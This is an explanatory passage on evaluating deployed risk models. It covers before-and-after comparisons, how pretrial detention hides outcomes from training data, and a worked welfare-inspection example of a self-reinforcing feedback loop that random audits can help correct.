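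An organisation that has introduced a model everywhere can still compare outcomes before and after, as the study of Kentucky's law did. A comparison group that didn't get the model can help rule out other causes, but only if outcomes in both groups would have followed the same trend without the model.

### Records that the model has shaped

Deployment also changes the data available for the next model. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date and has little opportunity to commit a new crime. If judges follow a risk score and detain the people it ranks highest, the court's records will contain almost no evidence of how those people would have behaved if released.

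Inspections can create a self-reinforcing error. Suppose two neighbourhoods each produce 1,000 welfare applications, and 10% in each contain a serious mistake. A model leads the city to investigate 200 applications in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second. Investigators find 20 mistakes in the first and five in the second. If the next model's developers treat every uninvestigated application as correct, the first neighbourhood will seem to have four times as many mistakes as the second. The new model will then direct even more investigations there.

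Training only on investigated applications would give the right rate of 10% for both neighbourhoods. But this can fail if caseworkers chose applications based on something the features don't record, as can happen when doctors select patients for testing.

The city could instead investigate some applications at random, whatever their score. Those investigations would usually find fewer mistakes than the ones the model recommends. If the city set aside 25 of its 250 investigations for this, it would find only two or three mistakes a year among them, so it would need many years of results to compare the two neighbourhoods.
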